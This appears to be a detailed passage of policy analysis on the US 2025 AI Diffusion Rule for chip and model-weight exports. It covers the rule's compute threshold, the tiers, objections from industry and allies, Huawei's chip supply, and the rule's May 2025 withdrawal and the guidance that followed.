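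BIS explained the red flag with the example of an American cloud company working for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm. The company could legally train the model, and the subsidiary could keep the weights in the United States. But paragraph 7 applied to a VEU's whole corporate group, wherever it trained the model. An American cloud company that had become a VEU would have needed permission to train a covered model in Virginia for a Brazilian customer, while a competitor without VEU status would only have had to ask about the customer's plans.

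### One model, two sites near Kuala Lumpur

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no open model was trained with enough operations to exempt it. The developer wants to serve Malaysian customers from a nearby data center that already has its chips.

The developer could use AIA to store the weights at a site that an American cloud company owns and operates. It would have to make sure the site met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, but it would not have to apply to BIS. Malaysian customers could then use the model through an API. They could also pay to fine-tune it, with up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations if the operator was a VEU. The developer would need a license to give a customer its own copy of the fine-tuned weights, and would probably not get one.

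The second site has equally good security but belongs to a Malaysian cloud company, which would hold the weights on its own servers. AIA would not apply, and BIS would presume that a license application should be denied. Hiring more guards or passing another assessment would not change this.

The developer might have avoided the problem by renting space in the Malaysian company's building and running its own servers there. An American company would then have held the weights, so AIA could have applied if the building met the security conditions. Paragraph 8 also accepted a site that a tier 1 company operated but did not own. A developer might also have argued that it was still the recipient when the weights were on the Malaysian company's servers, because BIS defined the "ultimate consignee" under AIA as the owner of the items. That argument would have defeated much of the purpose of the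 ownership test, and a cautious developer would have asked BIS first.

It could also have served Malaysia from Japan. Tokyo is about 5,300 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal in optical fiber takes at least 53 milliseconds to make the round trip. Few people would notice that delay in a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. The location would matter more to a bank or ministry that had to keep its data in Malaysia.

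Ownership matters for security because an American court can punish an American parent company that hands over a model or neglects its defenses. But the Malaysian government could send police to either building, and a hacker would look for the weaker network, whoever owned it. BIS could have let tier 2 owners earn an exception through stricter security or an agreement between governments, as it did for chips.

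### Does computing power measure capability?

BIS called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of training data and the computing power used. BIS found general agreement that, for a given design, more computing power produces a better model, though researchers disagree about how best to divide that power between a bigger model and more data.

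The measure is also practical because developers set a computing budget before training starts, so they would know early whether they needed a license. Tests of dangerous abilities come later, and their results depend on who runs them and how hard they try.

BIS also chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. This reasoning holds even if computing power is an inaccurate measure of danger, as long as most models above the threshold were still rare and closely held, which was true in January 2025.

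The main weakness is the condition that the design stays the same. Developers keep improving their designs and training methods, and BIS wrote that closed developers had used private advances to get more capability from the same computing power. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations in 2026 could easily be more capable than one trained with 2 × 10^26 in 2024, but only the older one would have needed a license. A model can also perform better if it does more computing while it works on an answer, but BIS counted only the computing used in training.

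The number of training operations also does not measure what a model has learned. BIS warned that models trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons. Such a specialized model could be dangerous even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations, while a much larger video-generation model might add little to that risk. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available. Until then, the threshold would have worked better for choosing which models to test than for judging whether a model was dangerous.

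### How many models passed the threshold

Developers rarely publish the computing power used to train their best closed models, so the number of models above 10^26 operations has to be estimated. One starting point is the size of developers' clusters. BIS seems to have expected clusters of 120,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. Running for 90 days at a fifth of their rated 8-bit speed, these clusters would perform about 3.7 × 10^26 and 9.8 × 10^26 operations.

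On those figures, an ordinary frontier training run was almost four times the threshold in 2025 and almost ten times the threshold in 2026. Five American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) were building clusters on roughly this scale. If each trained one to three such models a year, they would have produced 10 to 30 by the end of 2026. The true number could be outside this range, because some developers may have made several products from one large training run. Each fine-tuned version also has its own weights, so many more separate files would have needed protection.

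The threshold would therefore have gone from covering almost no models when BIS wrote it to covering most new frontier models within two years. BIS partly intended this, but the threshold would also have kept covering the models of 2025 after better ones had replaced them, unless open models made them eligible for the exemption.

Open models improved a great deal in 2025, but the best-known ones would not have changed the exemption. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights for each token. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, using 32 billion weights for each, and released it in July 2025. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3 and 3 × 10^24 for Kimi K2, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

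Both companies also published descriptions of their methods. Under the regulation's test, someone could match these models with a few times 10^24 operations, so the test exempted only closed models below that level, which needed no license anyway. The table shows how much computation an open model would have had to require before the test exempted any closed model that otherwise needed a license.

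| Operations needed to match the best open model | Closed model trained with 3.7 × 10^26 | Closed model trained with 9.8 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | License needed | License needed |
| 10^26 | License needed | License needed |
| 5 × 10^26 | Exempt | License needed |
| 2 × 10^27 | Exempt | Exempt |

Open models thus widened the exemption only if they had taken a lot of computation to train, however capable they were. A closed model that had taken 2 × 10^26 operations could be worse than Kimi K2 and still need a license, although BIS had said that nobody would have a reason to steal such a model. Conversely, if one company published a mediocre model that had taken more computation, its competitors could export better closed models without a license. The capability test in BIS's introduction would have avoided both results, but it would have led to regular arguments about benchmarks.

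### What control remains

Morrison Foerster reported that the November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091. The special rule for foreign-trained weights depended on that classification, so it no longer covers anything. An American developer no longer needs a license to put a model at the Malaysian-owned site just because its training used more than 10^26 operations, and BIS sets no security conditions for storing it there.

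More general US export controls can still cover unpublished weights, which count as technology under those rules. A developer may therefore need a license to send them to an embargoed country, a weapons program or a company on the Entity List. These controls depend on who receives the weights and for what purpose, so they do little to protect a copy that a legitimate customer stores insecurely.

The US government has also set up a voluntary safety review of new frontier models, but it does not decide where their weights may be stored. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the review exempts American companies' open models and that the White House had no plans to publish its framework.

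BIS has put one narrower condition on weights since it abandoned the 2025 rule. In January 2026, when it opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, it required exporters to verify several promises from buyers that rent out computing power. One was that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers would transfer weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agreed. Morrison Foerster does not list this condition among the main changes in the November 2026 rule.

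This condition has no threshold, so it covers small models as well as large ones. It does not protect American models, because it applies only to weights trained on the exported chips. Its wording could also affect open models, because a Chinese company that rented H200s and then published its model would be transferring the weights to undisclosed users. BIS did not repeat the publication exemption it had written into Supplement No. 10.

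## What companies and allied governments objected to, and the answers they got

The argument over the 2025 rule began before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, published in December 2024, Oracle executive Glueck (2024) called a draft the worst technology idea any government had ever had. The European Commission protested on 13 January 2025, the day BIS released the final text. BIS had received 67 public comments by mid-May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Most of the companies involved had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, Oracle and Microsoft rent them out, and Anthropic, which supported the rule, competes with other developers for a limited supply of them.

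### A rule issued in an administration's last week

BIS released the rule seven days before Donald Trump took office. Six trade associations, including the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), wrote to President Biden the same day (NFTC, *Export Controls Rulemaking*, 2025). They complained that BIS had not published a proposal or collected data from industry and universities, and that the next administration would have to fix the mistakes in a rule it had not helped write. NVIDIA called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, had already criticized the government's "insistence" on publishing before the handover, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

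BIS could legally issue the rule without first publishing a proposal and taking comments, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts its rules from that usual requirement. Congress does not vote on individual export rules, so BIS did not skip a legislative review.

In 2023, BIS had defended issuing a rule without first proposing it and taking comments by arguing that a delay would let Chinese buyers stockpile. That argument was weaker in 2025, because BIS gave companies 120 days before they had to comply with most of the rule. Anthropic reported "aggressive stockpiling" by Chinese firms during that period. Taking comments first would have added to the delay, but BIS had already given up much of the advantage of surprise.

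The charge of secrecy is only partly fair. On 5 January, Glueck (2025) discussed the draft's license exceptions, security standards and list of 20 favored countries in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. Companies with good contacts in Washington therefore knew a lot about the rule, though seeing a draft is not the same as being consulted on it. BIS had also asked the industry in October 2023 for other ways to stop diversion, including controls built into chips. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, described the response as "pretty lukewarm" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded in January 2025.

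The outgoing Democratic administration also had some Republican support. On 2 January the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China (2025) urged the Commerce Department to go ahead with the rule, but said people could reasonably disagree about the draft's complexity.

The rule's text is the best evidence for the associations' complaint. BIS published two different figures for the fine-tuning allowance, a template certificate that a buyer could truthfully sign while breaking the limit, and a reporting duty that, read literally, left out tier 2. Outside lawyers would probably have found these errors within a few weeks. The Semiconductor Industry Association sent its comments a month before the deadline so that the new administration could change the rule before companies had to comply.

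### Allies in the second tier

BIS put ten members of the European Union in tier 1 and 17 in tier 2. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece and the Baltic states among the 17. In their *Joint Statement*, European Commissioners Virkkunen and Šefčovič argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in a statement published by the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

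The single market is supposed to let a Polish company open a data center in Frankfurt on the same terms as a German one. Under the 2025 rule, the German company could have used the AIA exception to install any number of chips there, but the Polish company could not, because it was headquartered in a tier 2 country. The German company could not have used the exception for a data center in Warsaw either, which gave it a reason to keep its investment at home.

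Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that European researchers feared for plans to train AI models on public supercomputers. The EU's largest machines are in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, all in tier 1, but the EU body that owns or partly owns them, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, has its headquarters in Luxembourg, which was in tier 2. On a literal reading of the rule, it could not have used AIA to buy chips for a supercomputer in Germany. The problem seems to have been unintended, and BIS would probably have granted a license.

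BIS had some reason to judge EU countries separately. National authorities, not the Commission, issue export licenses and prosecute smugglers, and some do it better than others. But goods cross the EU's internal borders without customs checks. Someone could have diverted chips by driving them from Germany, a tier 1 country, to Hungary, so a strict limit on exports to Hungary would have been less effective than it appeared.

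DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for the European technology industry, asked BIS to put the whole EU in tier 1. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), who liked the rule's basic design, also recommended adding the entire EU to tier 1, along with Iceland, Israel and Switzerland, in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*. They considered these countries important markets with a low risk of smuggling. They gave no country-by-country evidence for this, but BIS had given none for its own list.

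The Semiconductor Industry Association proposed using the existing low-risk groups, A:5 and A:6. This would have satisfied most of the governments that complained, because the groups include all 17 EU members, India, Israel and Switzerland. They also include Singapore, where prosecutors alleged the $390 million server scheme that Anthropic cited. BIS drew up these groups for other kinds of trade, and a country that is a reliable partner in most of them can still be a convenient place to resell AI chips.

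Like Israel, India objected to its rank, but the limit on chips was also a practical problem. The Indian government announced in January 2025 that private suppliers would provide its national AI program with about 18,700 AI chips, including 12,896 H100s. Those H100s equal about a quarter of the country's three-year allocation, though some were already in India and would not have counted toward it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected India to reach its limit quickly and wanted the limit raised.

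The Gulf states were in a different position, because they had needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023. The rule added a limit for them but also a defined way to exceed it. They still wanted better terms, and officials from the United Arab Emirates discussed chip exports at the White House in March 2025, according to *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (Combs, 2025).

A country in tier 2 could negotiate a larger allocation, but BIS described no way for it to move up to tier 1. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this made the policy look designed to exclude the Global South permanently, and they wanted BIS to say openly that promotion was possible. Anthropic also proposed letting countries with good security and export controls move between tiers, but it wanted an agreement with any country at high risk of smuggling before American companies put more than 50,000 chips there. The agreement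 would require the country to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

BIS answered allied governments' objections in May 2025, when it announced the rule's withdrawal. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", the think tank FDD (2025) reported.

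### What the rule would have cost ordinary users

Companies also objected that BIS was regulating everyday computing to address a danger posed only by the most advanced models. Glueck said that banks use AI chips to detect fraud, hospitals use them in treatment, and business software increasingly includes AI features. He thought BIS should control specific dangerous uses and the few data centers large enough to train frontier models, sites that need so much electricity that nobody could hide one.

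That proposal would have been much easier on small users, but the size of a building is little guide to who is renting the chips inside or whether smaller shipments have gone missing on the way. Glueck dismissed worries about diversion as unfounded because companies closely track their equipment. This is persuasive for a data center that Oracle runs itself, but much less so for a server sold through two resellers. Goodrich thought BIS could not find diverted chips without a scheme that covered every country, because it had few enforcement staff and no record of where the world's chips were.

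Some of Glueck's criticisms no longer applied to the final text. He considered the exception for small orders (LPP) nearly worthless because, in the draft as he described it, purchases by all companies counted toward a country's limit. The final rule gave each company its own LPP allowance, which did not count toward the country's limit.

Glueck also wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent. For that to be right, American and allied buyers together would have had to account for no more than a fifth of sales. Nvidia's accounts make this hard to believe. In the year to January 2025, it earned 47 percent of its revenue from customers billed in the United States and another 16 percent from customers billed in Taiwan. These figures cannot give the true share of tier 2, because chips often end up somewhere other than the billing address.

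NVIDIA complained that the rule covered technology found in gaming computers. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who studies computing power and AI policy, answered on the ChinaTalk podcast that the tier 2 limits applied only to data center chips, so "any gamer in Saudi Arabia, UAE, India is fine". But he warned that a fixed performance threshold would eventually catch ordinary products, perhaps including a high-end Apple processor, because chips keep improving and more software uses AI. He called export controls "a blunt tool" that would need regular updating.

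Chipmakers had a more technical problem that got little public attention. Under a separate rule on advanced wafers, published a day after the 2025 rule, factories could not rely on a designer's specifications unless BIS had approved the designer. The Semiconductor Industry Association explained that a factory working for an unapproved designer would not know the TPP of the chips it was making. The factory needed that number to apply for a license, and BIS needed it to count the shipment against a country's limit.

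Heim argued that the rule could reduce paperwork, because a universal VEU would need one approval instead of a license for each shipment. This was an improvement for the Gulf and Central Asia, but not for Poland, India or Malaysia, where most buyers had not previously needed a license.

The savings would also have gone mainly to the largest companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that universal status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few cloud providers. Goodrich agreed that those providers would find it much easier to qualify, since they already had lawyers, large compliance teams and FedRAMP approvals, but he was less troubled by this. He asked whether a small Nepalese company that could not meet the security conditions should be building an AI data center at all. That question is reasonable for a site that would store frontier models, but harder to justify for one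 that would run a translation service for local businesses. However, the translation site might have needed no more chips than LPP allowed.

Microsoft opposed the limits even though it stood to gain from universal status. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted to keep the security standards and the restrictions on dangerous uses but remove the second tier and the limits on quantity. He argued that customers would not commit to Microsoft's services unless they were confident of getting more computing power later.

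Smith's example was a $700 million expansion in Poland, which he had just announced in Warsaw with Prime Minister Donald Tusk. The rule would probably not have stopped this project. Even with nothing spent on buildings, power or cooling, $700 million would have bought roughly 30,000 H100s at about $23,500 each, well below Poland's allocation of 49,900. As a universal VEU, Microsoft would not have drawn on that allocation anyway, and could have placed up to 7 percent of its own computing power in Poland. Smith's point about confidence is stronger, because BIS had set no allocations after 2027 and data centers are built to last well beyond then.

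TechNet, an association of technology companies, also wanted to keep parts of the rule. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), it asked for controls based on specific risks, but supported the country-based approach and more money for BIS. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. McCormick (2025), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the rule or fundamentally change its structure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to any restriction on the spread of American models, arguing that developers improve their models by learning from users all over the world.

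### Supporters, and those who wanted more

Supporters' main argument for a worldwide rule was that smugglers move to countries the controls don't cover. BIS had extended its controls to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected that new controls on Malaysia and Thailand would only push smuggling to India or Latin America. A license requirement for every country avoids the delay between smugglers finding a new route and regulators closing it, but it also regulates many buyers who have done nothing wrong.

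They also doubted that the government could replace a general rule with separate deals. Four departments review license applications, and a large application can go through many rounds of questions. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker a single agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Without a common policy, they warned, the government might unintentionally approve very little.

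Anthropic's argument relied more on scarcity. American developers could not get all the chips they wanted, and the United States was short of grid equipment, so a data center built abroad might replace one at home. Anthropic feared that cheap power and foreign subsidies would draw AI infrastructure overseas, as they had drawn the production of chips, solar panels and batteries. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made the same comparison. They agreed with critics that the rule was too complicated but still wanted export controls to discourage companies from moving AI abroad.

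Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, told a symposium in April 2025 that Nvidia had "done just fine" because of extraordinary demand. His argument was roughly that when chips are scarce, limiting foreign sales costs Nvidia little, because American buyers will take the chips that Malaysian buyers cannot. His evidence was weak for the 2025 rule, since nobody yet had to comply with its limits. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, predicted on the ChinaTalk podcast that Nvidia would lose sales because Western countries did not have enough data centers to hold the extra chips. The same shortage makes the requirement to keep half of a company's computing power in the United States seem more burdensome. An American company that could not get electricity in Virginia would also have had to slow its expansion in Norway and Japan once it reached the limit.

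Anthropic also cited an analysis by the research organization Epoch AI as a sign that earlier controls had worked. The analysis found that since late 2021, the computing power used to train leading American models had grown about fivefold a year, compared with threefold for Chinese models. But this gap in growth rates began about a year before BIS imposed its first AI chip controls in October 2022, so something else must have caused it, at least initially.

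Several supporters of the rule thought it was too weak. The leaders of the House Select Committee wanted to deny advanced chips to any country with a Chinese military base. They also wanted to deny the weights of closed models to any country that hosted Huawei's cloud computing. This second ban would have extended beyond tier 2 to Ireland, one of the 18 favored partners, because Huawei runs cloud services there. The leaders also wanted BIS to revise the rule more than once a year, since Chinese companies could change their methods faster than that.

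Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy made the most specific proposal, which concerned the LPP exception. Like Anthropic, they worried that shell companies would abuse it. They suggested cutting the limit from about 1,700 H100s to about 300, then doubling it every year for three years. The limit would have reached about 2,400 in the fourth year, higher than the one they considered too generous, so their proposal would have delayed large unreviewed purchases but not permanently prevented them.

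They would have loosened the rule elsewhere. They thought the 7 percent limit on how much of its computing power a universal VEU could put in one tier 2 country added almost nothing to security, given the 25 percent limit for tier 2 as a whole. But the 7 percent limit also restricted how many of a company's chips a single host government could seize, which they did not discuss.

Heim noted that the rule did not restrict most remote access by Chinese companies. MIRI, a research institute that works on catastrophic risks from AI, focused least on the commercial argument. In its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), MIRI asked how export controls could relate to a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development, and told BIS to plan for better algorithms and for uses of computing power other than pre-training.

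### Would buyers have turned to China?

The most important prediction was that tier 2 buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Smith compared AI with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei had won much of the world market within a decade, and called the rule a gift to China's AI industry. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told The National (2025) that the rule would pressure countries to choose a side and could alienate important partners. The Semiconductor Industry Association noted that Alibaba was expanding its cloud services abroad and that Huawei had opened a data center in Egypt. It argued that foreign customers might accept a less advanced supplier if it was reliable.

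Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the rule, denied that export controls were driving China to build its own chip industry. He told an audience in Washington that January that China had been doing so before the controls and would continue, and that the controls only made it harder. His argument answers the objection that the rule would encourage Chinese production, but not Smith's worry about Chinese sales.

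The comparison with 5G is less apt than it sounds, because Huawei could supply mobile networks around the world partly by having its chips made in Taiwan, which the United States largely stopped in 2020. For AI chips, Huawei depends on Chinese factories that cannot buy the best chipmaking equipment, so a dissatisfied buyer in Brazil could turn to Huawei only if it had chips to spare.

It had few in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who succeeded Estevez, told a House committee that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips during the year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. Anthropic's comment gives the performance of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, as 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 12,480. So Huawei's entire output would have come to at most

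200,000 × 12,480 ≈ 2.5 billion TPP

or about three country allocations. More than 100 countries were in tier 2.

Kessler had an interest in giving a low figure because it made the controls look effective, and other estimates were higher. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. Those chips would provide about 7.5 billion TPP, or nine and a half times one country's allocation. If Huawei kept to the plan and exported a third of them, it could supply three countries with as much computing power as BIS allowed each of them over three years. The objection was therefore much weaker for 2025 than for the end of the period the limits covered.

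Chinese buyers would have competed for those chips. Anthropic cited reports that Chinese companies had received a million Nvidia H20s in 2024 and had ordered another 1.3 million by early 2025. Nvidia had weakened the H20 to comply with American rules, and the companies ordering it had better access to Huawei's products than anyone else. Their orders are good evidence that buyers preferred Nvidia even at reduced performance. Part of the reason is that most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips. Huawei's 910C also uses more electricity for the same work, because it does about half as many operations per watt as Nvidia's GB200.

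US policy on chip sales to China also affects how many chips Huawei can export. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, as Feith, a former US official, testified to the Senate. That gave Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, which left fewer Huawei chips for buyers elsewhere. The January 2026 decision to consider sales of the more powerful H200 could reduce Chinese demand for Huawei's chips and leave more for export.

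The few known attempts to sell Huawei's chips abroad were small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of them by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Even if all 3,000 had been 910Cs, they would have equaled less than 5 percent of Malaysia's allocation. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand chips of an older model to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a sale. Meanwhile, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated for far more Nvidia chips.

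The buyers who made these choices expected to get American chips, whereas Smith's prediction was about buyers who had used up their allocation. BIS announced the rule's withdrawal before the limits took effect, so a cloud company in Riyadh never had to choose between buying from Huawei and going without. Its preference for Nvidia in 2025 shows which product it liked better, which neither side had disputed.

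Such a buyer could instead have rented computing power from an American company, applied for VEU status, waited for its government to negotiate a larger allocation, or made do with less. The rule also discouraged buying from Huawei, because an applicant for VEU status had to eliminate its dependence on Chinese AI chips. A company that bought a few thousand Ascend chips to fill a temporary gap might have lost the chance to buy hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips as a VEU.

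Chinese AI could also spread without Chinese chips. DeepSeek released its R1 model one week after BIS announced the rule, and Rhodium Group judged that R1 dramatically lowered the barrier to the spread of AI worldwide. Anyone can download R1 and run it on Nvidia hardware. Foreign companies could have adopted Chinese models with or without the rule, so the popularity of these models since 2025 is not evidence of the chip limits' effect.

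### How many orders would have reached the limits

Both sides made claims about quantity with very little data. The White House had said that the overwhelming majority of orders would fall under LPP. Even if that was true, those orders could account for a small share of the chips, because one large cloud company can buy more chips than thousands of universities combined. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy correctly observed that most data centers hold far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, but BIS applied the allocation to a whole country's purchases over three years.

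Malaysia could have quickly used up its allocation of 49,900 H100s. Patel estimated that the country had been adding around three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the full allocation would have needed about 70 megawatts, a little over 2 percent of three gigawatts. Much of the new capacity was for ordinary computing, and large American companies could have built under universal status. Even so, local and Chinese-linked demand for a small part of that capacity would have used up the allocation.

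In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the largest of the later orders, allowing G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or their equivalent. Each order comes to about 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times a country's allocation and a third more than the doubled allocation a government could negotiate. It also exceeds the 1.58 billion TPP that BIS would have let a national VEU own at the end of 2025, but it would have fit within the limit for the following April.

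Under the 2025 rule, G42 could have had its chips about five months later if it had passed the interagency review and the two governments had reached an agreement. For a company in that position, the security conditions and the negotiations would have mattered more than the limit. The limit would have been a much greater constraint on a smaller company in Malaysia or India with no prospect of VEU status. Such companies appear far less often in the public debate than Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft, and no public record shows how many of them had orders planned for 2026 and 2027 that BIS would have refused.

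## The May 2025 withdrawal and the eighteen months before formal repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced the 2025 rule's "rescission" in a press release, but it had not yet issued the planned regulation that would remove the text. According to the press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with the countries in the second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

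BIS also promised a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out that the agency gave no timeline and did not describe the contents. BIS had earlier spoken of "a much simpler rule", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, where his government was negotiating chip sales to Gulf states.

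BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) describes them as a shift from trying to limit how many chips went to each country to pressing companies to check their own customers, under threat of penalties.

### What the three documents asked of companies

Guidance cannot create a license requirement, but it can make an existing one easier to violate, because many export violations depend on what a company knew. A supplier that ignored a published warning sign would find it hard to claim ignorance. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) warned that the guidance gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger a duty to get a license.

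The strictest document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), concerned Huawei's AI chips. General Prohibition 10, an existing American export rule, forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item under American jurisdiction while knowing that it is connected to an export violation. BIS reasoned that advanced Chinese chips probably depended on American design software or chipmaking equipment, so sending the design to a factory and the finished chip back to the designer probably required licenses. It therefore presumed that the prohibition covered Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

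A data center operator that wanted these chips had to confirm with its supplier that BIS had authorized both steps. The only exception was for companies that obtained a chip solely to test what it could do. Supplement No. 10 would have required only applicants for VEU status to end their dependence on Chinese AI chips. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* noted that the new warning applied to any company in the world.

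BIS's first press release said that using Huawei's chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation, but the agency removed that phrase within days, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). The guidance stayed in place. China's Ministry of Commerce responded that those who complied with it "must bear corresponding legal responsibilities". An operator in Malaysia with business in both countries could therefore face US penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for refusing them.

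The law firm Akin suggested that the US government might also be using the warning as leverage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025). A country that could not safely buy from Huawei would have more reason to accept American security terms in return for American chips.

In a policy statement, BIS (2025) also warned that companies and individuals might need a license for activities that supported training AI models for companies headquartered in China, other D:5 countries or Macau. A supplier might need one to sell chips to a data center operator that would use them for such training, an operator might need one to transfer chips it already had, and an American might need one to provide any support. In each case, the requirement depended on knowledge that the model would serve military intelligence or help produce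 weapons of mass destruction.

An operator could still rent chips to a Chinese retailer that wanted to train a shopping assistant. A Chinese AI developer with military customers was a much riskier client, because "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no rule. For an operator that needed new American chips every few years, being listed could be worse than a fine. The press release said this warning covered both training and running Chinese models, but the policy statement mentions only training.

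The most practical demands were in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS told suppliers to find out when a new customer was founded, who owned it and what it would do with the chips. A supplier was also supposed to get a written statement that the end user was authorized to operate at the data center and that the site could run the servers. BIS recommended visiting the site or using an independent auditor. Such inspections were a sensible check on smugglers, since a shell company will struggle to show an inspector enough power and cooling for thousands of chips.

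BIS said that data centers able to run at least 10 megawatts of advanced servers deserved extra scrutiny. That is enough power for roughly 7,100 H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, which could perform 10^26 operations in 82 days at full rated speed. BIS did not explain how it chose the 10-megawatt threshold.

Some of the 11 warning signs were too broad to be very useful. One was that a customer had received no advanced chips before October 2022, and another was that it had received some but had bought many more since. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so almost every growing AI data center company fits one of these descriptions.

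BIS was also inconsistent about Chinese cloud customers. It saw a warning sign if a company renting out computing power could not affirm that none of its users were headquartered in China. Later in the same document, it suggested a narrower promise that the company was not providing chips to train models for parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. A cloud company whose Chinese customers only ran finished models could make the narrower promise but not the broader one.

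These checks were no substitute for the security conditions in Supplement No. 10. BIS now wanted suppliers to ask whether a building had enough electricity, but it did not tell them to ask about guards, staff vetting or the protection of model weights.

### What exporters could rely on

An agency can tell its staff not to enforce a regulation, but it must issue another regulation to remove the text. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the rule had taken effect on 13 January 2025. The May announcement did not repeal the rule, so the tiers, the license exceptions, ECCN 4E091 and all 19 conditions in Supplement No. 10 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

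The last three security conditions formally came due on 15 January 2026. That same day, BIS published its new policy on H200 sales to China, which amended parts 742, 744 and 748 of the export regulations but did not remove Supplement No. 10 from part 748.

Law firms generally told clients to go back to the earlier rules. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised that the rules in place before the 2025 rule remained in effect, and Miller & Chevalier described a return to the rules as they stood in December 2024. This advice was reasonable but hard to apply, because the 2025 rule had replaced parts of the older text. Exporters who read the current regulations found a worldwide license requirement and had to consult older versions to work out which parts of it BIS still enforced.

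| Export | Text of the 2025 rule | BIS's position after May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class chips to a German company in Germany | License, unless an exception such as AIA applied | No license |
| Top-class chips to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | License, unless an exception such as LPP applied | No license |
| Top-class chips to an Emirati company in the Emirates | License, unless an exception applied | License, as since 2023 |
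| Top-class chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License, usually refused | License, though BIS did not say so explicitly until May 2026 |
| Controlled closed weights to a Brazilian company | License, usually refused | No license under ECCN 4E091 |

The Malaysian cloud company could now order its 10,000 H100s without a license, without using up any national allocation, and without meeting any of the requirements in Supplement No. 10. The site would need about 14 megawatts, so the company's supplier would have had reason to look closely at the site's ownership and power supply. The company would also have had to be ready for questions about its Chinese customers.

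A company could not count on the same terms for a second order. BIS had promised a replacement rule without saying what it would contain, and Kirkland & Ellis warned that it was unclear whether new license requirements would follow. WilmerHale was watching for new controls on closed model weights and a new version of the exception for small orders. BIS also had not promised any notice period before it resumed enforcement.

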